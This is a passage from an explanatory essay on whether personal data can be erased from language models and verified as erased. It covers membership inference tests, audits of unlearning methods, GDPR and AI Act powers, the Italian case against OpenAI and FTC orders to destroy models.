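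Yoon and colleagues accept much of this. They agree that non-disclosure is often enough when the only goal is to control the output, and they would tolerate "unlearning" as an umbrella term if people said each time what it guarantees. Bogen and colleagues suggest that suppression is what most interested parties really care about. They expect judges and regulators to settle for reasonable efforts, partly because they doubt that the technology will improve much soon. The disagreement is therefore smaller than the titles of the two papers suggest, and concerns what a company may claim to have done. This matters because a person who hears that a model has "unlearned" her data will probably believe the data is gone.

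For privacy, the answer seems to depend on the person's complaint. If Marta Lind objects that the court report harms her when strangers read about it, suppression addresses her complaint, and removal alone might not. If she objects that the developer never had the right to use her forum post, suppression doesn't address that. Bogen and colleagues note that when the complaint is a lack of consent, removal may be enough even if the model can still make inferences about the person from other people's data. Whether the law accepts suppression as erasure is a separate question.

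Suppression also requires the company to run the model itself, but anyone can run an open-weight model. A developer that wants to protect Marta Lind in such a model has to change the weights before publishing them, and people who download the model can compress it, train it further and compare it with the previous version.

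## Checking erasure, and what supervisors can order

Suppose a developer tells Marta Lind that it has removed the court report from its model. She can ask the chatbot about the case, but an answer that leaves the report out is weak evidence that it was removed. Under Article 58(1) of the GDPR, an authority investigating her complaint can demand information, carry out audits and get access to the company's premises, equipment and data. That access should include the model's weights and training records. The authority would still need a test that distinguishes a model without her data from one that has the data but does not output it.

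### Testing for a single text

Membership inference tests whether a text was in a model's training data. The simplest form measures the probability the model assigns to the text and treats a high probability as a sign that the text was in the data. This works badly because the probability mostly reflects how ordinary the text is. A routine notice that was not in the training data can score higher than an unusual forum post that was.

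Better tests use reference models, which the tester trains on similar data, some with the text and some without it. The likelihood ratio attack, one of the strongest, takes the score s that the model gives the text and computes

Λ = P(s | trained with the text) / P(s | trained without the text)

If models trained on Marta Lind's post produce such a score three times as often as models trained without it, Λ is 3, which is some evidence of training. Researchers usually summarise a test by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random training text scores higher than a random text from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

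Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested the limits of this attack in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, training more than 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion weights. Under normal training conditions, the AUC stayed below 0.7 for every model they attacked, and for the largest it was 0.553, little better than guessing. Doubling the number of reference models from 128 to 256 improved the result by only 0.2%. Repetition had a larger effect, as one small model's AUC was 0.620 when it trained on every text once and 0.744 when it trained twice on half as many texts. They found no correlation between a text's vulnerability to this attack and its vulnerability to extraction, so a developer can't use one test in place of the other.

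Some earlier studies reported an AUC of around 0.8. They treated texts from before a model's cutoff date as training data and newer texts as outside it, so a test could succeed just by telling old texts from new ones.

### The test under nearly ideal conditions

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, avoided this problem by repeating a late stage of the real training run of OLMo 2, an open model with 1 billion weights. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data and the order in which it was used. The stage covered 50 billion tokens, and the researchers replaced 0.135% of them with their own documents. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random. They compared the resulting model with the institute's own, which had been trained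 on neither document.

Seeing a new document once raised the probability of each of its tokens by about 2% on average. In 85% of the pairs, the inserted document gained more than the one left out, so the effect is beyond doubt across thousands of documents. It is much less useful for judging a single document. The AUC was 0.767, and with a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the documents left out, the test found only 3.8% of those inserted. If 0.2% of the documents examined were in the training data, more than 99 out of 100 that the test flagged would be false alarms. A refinement that allows for differences in length raised the share of inserted documents found to 8.8%.

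No outsider has such a perfect comparison model. With none at all, the best test reached an AUC of 0.566. Copies help a great deal, as the figures for scientific papers show:

| Times the model saw the paper | Average rise in each token's probability | Papers found, at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 6% |
| 2 | 4% | 14% |
| 4 | 8% | 41% |
| 8 | 17% | 79% |

The rows for repeated papers cover only about 100 pairs each, so their detection rates are rough, but a developer could probably detect the court report if most of its 40 copies were in the corpus. The forum post is harder to detect, although short, formulaic texts are an exception. With a threshold set for Stack Exchange posts alone, the test found 52% of those the model had seen once. Banaei and colleagues inserted their documents late in training, whereas a post from a web crawl would usually come earlier, with trillions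 of tokens after it, so it would probably leave a fainter trace.

Missed texts matter more than false alarms when a test is used to check a deletion. A test that misses 96% of the texts in the training data will usually not detect Marta Lind's post, whether or not the developer has deleted it.

Collections of documents are much easier to detect than single documents. Thirteen matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a set of documents, but the researchers needed 87 pairs when they could compare the model only with an earlier published version. A newspaper with an archive could use such a test, and so could an authority that combines many people's complaints. Both would need similar texts that were certainly not in the corpus. Training on other scientific papers made papers the model never saw about 4% more probable per token, a larger effect than that of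 inserting a paper into the corpus.

### Why weights alone cannot prove a deletion

Even a perfect test of the weights would not settle the question, according to Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A developer that uses approximate unlearning claims that its model is close to one retrained without the deleted data.
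2. Different datasets can produce the same model.
3. The original model, unchanged, may therefore be one that training without the data could have produced.
4. So the developer could meet its claim without changing the model at all.

The second premise can hold even for a model with billions of weights, because each training step uses only the average of the changes computed from a batch of texts. Suppose a batch with Marta Lind's post raises one weight by 0.003. A batch without it can also average 0.003, and a developer with a huge corpus can search for one that comes close for all the weights together. Training on a series of such substitutes would produce nearly the same model without using her post.

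Nobody would arrive at those weights by accident, but the weights don't record what the developer actually did. Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only auditable claim a developer can make is that it used a particular algorithm designed for outside scrutiny.

With sharded training, for example, the developer could give the authority the list of texts in each shard, the weights saved before the model trained on Marta Lind's post, and the record of the training that followed. An auditor could repeat part of that training and compare the results, allowing for small differences because the same training on different hardware may not give identical weights. Banaei and colleagues did something similar when they reconstructed the order of OLMo 2's data and checked their insertions against a fixed list. They could do this because the institute that developed OLMo 2 publishes details that a commercial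 developer keeps secret.

The developer would have to commit to its records during training, for instance by depositing a digital fingerprint of each record with a third party. Otherwise, it could write a log afterwards that lists the substitute batches.

*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) also argues that definitions of unlearning based on retraining are generally not auditable. It proposes testing whether a model's outputs are statistically independent of the information to be forgotten, which an auditor can do without a retrained model. This test addresses the concern of someone who fears exposure, but not of someone who objects to any use of her post, because a model can be trained on a post without its outputs showing any sign of it.

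### An audit that first tests itself

A chatbot provider that fine-tunes a model on its users' chats is in a better position, because it knows which texts it added and can feasibly repeat the fine-tuning. *Deletion You Can Check* (Gulati and Wunder, November 2026) proposes an audit for this situation. The audit first checks its test on a model fine-tuned again without the deleted texts, then uses the test to judge a deletion method that needs less computation.

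Many studies treat an AUC near 0.5 as proof of forgetting, because it means the test can't distinguish the deleted texts from texts the model never saw. Gulati and Wunder fine-tuned two small models, with 1 billion and 1.5 billion weights, on 1,000 texts each, then repeated the process without 200 of them. For scientific abstracts, the AUC was about 0.47 with both models, as it should be. For books, it was 0.122 and 0.257. Values far below 0.5 separate two groups as clearly as values far above it, so the test wrongly failed models that had never been fine-tuned on the 200 texts.

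The likely cause was that the books for comparison came from a different pool from the deleted ones. When Gulati and Wunder took unused books from the same pool, the AUC for one of the models moved from 0.257 to 0.523. Their audit therefore accepts a test only if it gives between 0.45 and 0.55 for the retrained model. An unlearning method then has to meet three conditions in the same run:

- (a) The AUC for the deleted texts also lies between 0.45 and 0.55.
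- (b) The model has moved at least half as far on the deleted texts as retraining would move it, and at most a fifth as far on the texts it should keep.
- (c) Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, has risen by no more than 10% on the kept texts and on unseen ones.

For (b), they calculate

shift(P) = (L(unlearned, P) − L(original, P)) / (L(retrained, F) − L(original, F))

where L is a model's average prediction error, F the deleted texts, and P either the deleted or the kept texts. Suppose the error on the deleted chats is 1.2 in the original model, 2.2 after retraining and 1.8 after unlearning. The shift is 0.6, which is enough. If the error on the kept chats has also risen, from 1.2 to 1.5, the shift there is 0.3, and the method fails because it has damaged the model in general.

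Gulati and Wunder tried three unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation, each combined with further training on the kept texts. None of the settings they tried passed. In one series, four of seven settings brought the average AUC close to 0.5, but perplexity on the kept texts rose to between about 13 times and 49 million times its earlier level. An auditor who checked only the AUC would have accepted ruined models. An ordinary update that deleted nothing also moved one model 13% of the way towards the retrained one, so a small shift in that direction is not evidence of deletion.

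An authority that has the model from both before and after a deletion can learn more than one that has only the final version. By comparing the two versions, Gulati and Wunder almost always ranked texts that retraining had removed above other texts, with an AUC above 0.99. But if only one text in 100 had been deleted, between 37% and 79% of the flags would be correct.

The results cover only fine-tuning, on two small models and two collections of text. The audit could help with Marta Lind's chats, but not with the court report, because nobody can repeat a commercial pre-training run just to calibrate a test.

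### What the public summary tells people

Before a person can ask a developer to delete their data, they have to suspect that the developer has it. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires a public training summary. According to the Act's recitals, this summary should help people with legitimate interests to enforce their rights, but it need not be technically detailed.

OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra names Common Crawl, which has a public index of the pages in each snapshot, so she can look up the court report's 40 addresses there. If they are listed, the report was in a source that OpenAI used, though OpenAI may have filtered it out. She can then make an access request for specific pages, which is harder to dismiss as vague. An authority can also check the public summary against the developer's records. The summary doesn't show whether the weights retained anything.

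### What an authority can order

If an authority finds a breach, Article 58(2) of the GDPR gives it a range of corrective powers. Most of them could matter to Marta Lind:

| Power | Possible use against a developer |
|---|---|
| Warn about planned processing | Tell it before training that its plan would probably breach the GDPR |
| Reprimand | Record that training on the court report was unlawful |
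| Order it to comply with a person's request | Make it carry out an erasure that it refused |
| Order it to bring processing into line, in a set way and by a set date | Require a filter now and a new model within a year |
| Order it to tell people about a data breach | Make it inform users that a fault exposed their chats |
| Limit or ban processing, for a time or for good | Stop it from running the model |
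| Order correction, erasure or restriction | Have the report deleted from the dataset, and from the weights if they contain it |
| Fine | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

Authorities can also withdraw certifications and stop transfers of data outside the EU. According to the EDPB's 2024 opinion on AI, an authority may order a developer to erase the part of a dataset that it processed unlawfully. Where that is impossible, the authority may order the erasure of the whole dataset, the model or both, if this is proportionate. It should consider the risks to people, the seriousness of the breach, the volume of data, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. It may also take into account that the developer could retrain the model instead. An authority can order erasure even if nobody has asked for it.

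The opinion then distinguishes three scenarios in which a developer trained a model unlawfully:

1. The model retains personal data and the developer runs it. If the authority orders the developer to delete the data, the developer can't go on using that data in the model. If the developer relies on legitimate interest for running the model, its earlier breach counts against it in the balancing test.
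2. The model retains personal data and another company runs it. That company must check, in as much detail as the risks require, that the developer did not build the model unlawfully. It should look at the source of the data and at any findings by an authority or court.
3. The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone runs it. The GDPR then does not apply to running the model, so the earlier breach does not make that unlawful.

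A small firm that buys access to a model can hardly examine trillions of tokens, so it will mostly check the model by reading what the developer and the authorities have published. That check is easy to pass if no authority ever rules on the training.

One objection to the rule for anonymous models is that it lets a developer profit from unlawful training. The EDPB replies that authorities can still act against the training itself, and that the developer must prove that its model is anonymous. For these cases, its opinion refers back to the full list of measures, including deletion of the model, but does not explain whether an authority could order the deletion of a model that no longer contains anyone's data.

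### Italy against OpenAI

The best-known use of these powers in an AI case is Italy's action against OpenAI. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT caused a data breach. The Italian authority, the Garante, opened an investigation on its own initiative after press reports, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and ChatGPT was offline there until 28 April. The IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reports that OpenAI had by then agreed to make its privacy policy more visible and to offer EU residents a form for refusing the use of their data for training. OpenAI also introduced a system for checking users' ages.

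In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It found, among other things, that the company had not shown that it had identified a legal basis before training began, had informed people inadequately and had not reported the breach to the Garante. It also ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media, but took no action on the model itself.

The Court of Rome (2026) annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 without examining any of these findings, holding that the Garante no longer had the power to decide. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish company as its EU establishment in February 2024, after the Italian proceedings began but before they ended. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that were already over, and had sent only continuing ones to Ireland. The judge rejected this distinction, relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion under which a pending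 case passes to the new lead authority if no final decision has been taken. She reasoned that otherwise an authority would have to examine the merits to find out whether it was competent.

*Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the judgment, doubts that the Irish authority can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had any establishment in Ireland, which would leave no authority able to punish it. It gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company with no EU establishment that about a dozen authorities are investigating in parallel. Under the court's reasoning, DeepSeek could end all those cases by opening an office in one member state just before the first fine. The Garante (2026) reports that in 2025 it restricted two companies behind DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data, and that order would be vulnerable to the same move.

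The judge would answer that the cases do not disappear, since under the 2019 opinion the lead authority continues them. That seems right for unlawful training if the weights still contain the data, because the breach then continues as long as the model runs. But a case about a failure to inform people in 2023 may disappear. Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* lists no further step in the case after the annulment.

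The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls the Garante's decision the only final one in Europe on ChatGPT's launch. It contrasts the lost fine with the ban, which changed the product within weeks.

### American orders to destroy models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has gone further than European authorities by ordering companies to destroy models. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had misrepresented its use of Facebook data, to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it, according to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*. In 2021 it issued a similar order to Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. Most earlier orders had let companies keep what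 they built with the data, as Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021) notes. The commission's acting chair compared the new remedy to making a company give up money it had earned by deception.

In 2022 the commission applied the remedy to WW, formerly Weight Watchers, whose Kurbo app had collected children's data without their parents' consent. WW had to destroy "models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with that data and state under penalty of perjury that it had done so, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022).

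These orders avoid two problems that European authorities face. They depend on whether the company used personal data to build the model, regardless of whether the model contains any. The commission also doesn't have to find traces in the weights, because it relies on someone who can go to prison for lying about what the company did. This is evidence about the procedure, as Thudi and colleagues demand, but it depends on the witness rather than on records that others can check.

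All three orders concerned fairly narrow products, and the commission has become less enthusiastic about such orders. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* reports that Commissioner Mark Meador called deleting data and algorithms "the more extreme measures", though he kept all options open. The same day, the commission settled with the dating companies OkCupid and Match Group, which agreed to stop allegedly deceptive data practices. Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* reports that the commission has also set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, citing the Trump administration's AI policy. The Rytr order did not concern deleting a model, but its withdrawal shows that the commission is now reluctant to impose strict orders on AI companies.

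### Where orders stop working

An order binds the company that receives it. If a developer has published a model's weights, an authority can make it remove the download page and notify the recipients it knows of, but copies already downloaded remain. A company that runs a copy becomes responsible for any personal data in it, so authorities could pursue that company separately. The GDPR does not apply to someone who runs a copy for purely personal purposes.

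Erasure is also difficult when one model is built from another, as when customers fine-tune a model or developers train a smaller model on a larger one's output. Fine-tuning does not remove the trace of the original data. When Banaei and colleagues put their model through the full process that turns OLMo 2 into an assistant, 89% of the average effect of the inserted documents remained. A model trained only on another model's output was not trained on the documents themselves, so whether it contains Marta Lind's data depends on what that output included about her. An order covering algorithms "developed using" children's data, as in the WW case, might not reach such a model, but one covering algorithms that "originated" in the data, as in the Cambridge Analytica case, probably would.

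Proportionality limits how severe an order can be. No authority is likely to make a company withdraw a model that millions of people use because of one old court report, and a court would probably overturn such an order. Days before the Rome judgment, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon because the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality, although the court largely upheld the findings of breach. Because an authority can set deadlines, it could instead order the developer to filter answers about Marta Lind at once, leave the report out of its next model and retire the old model by a certain date. This would cost far less than immediate retraining, and the authority could check two of the three steps from outside.

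### Checking afterwards or supervising before

Ireland's Data Protection Commission mostly tries to avoid such orders by holding voluntary talks with companies before launch, which it calls a "quasi-regulatory sandbox". The method's main strength is its timing, because at that stage a developer can still delete a text from a dataset with an ordinary search. In June 2024 Meta agreed to pause its plans to train on European users' posts. When it began training almost a year later, it had better notices, an easier way to object, software that removed identifying details, and output filters.

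The Cross-Border Data Forum acknowledges these results but objects that engagement sets no legal precedent and does not show other companies what the rules are. A person such as Marta Lind also has no part in the talks and can't appeal against their outcome. Engagement depends on what companies choose to disclose. A company can also launch without talking to the commission, although the commission can still go to court, as it did against X.

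Checking afterwards deals with what a model actually does, and can lead to a public decision that others can cite and a court can review. But it comes when removal is most expensive, the available tests miss most individual texts, and the Italian case ended after three years without a ruling on whether the training was lawful. Complaints do no better; noyb's case for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, for example, has long been pending.

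The two methods could support each other if authorities used the talks before launch to secure the evidence needed for a later check. A developer could keep the order of its training data and saved copies of the weights, and deposit fingerprints of both. It could also leave out a random sample of similar documents, as Banaei and colleagues did, so that an auditor has texts that were certainly not in the corpus. Setting aside this sample takes little effort before training, but can't be done once the model has been trained on all the documents.
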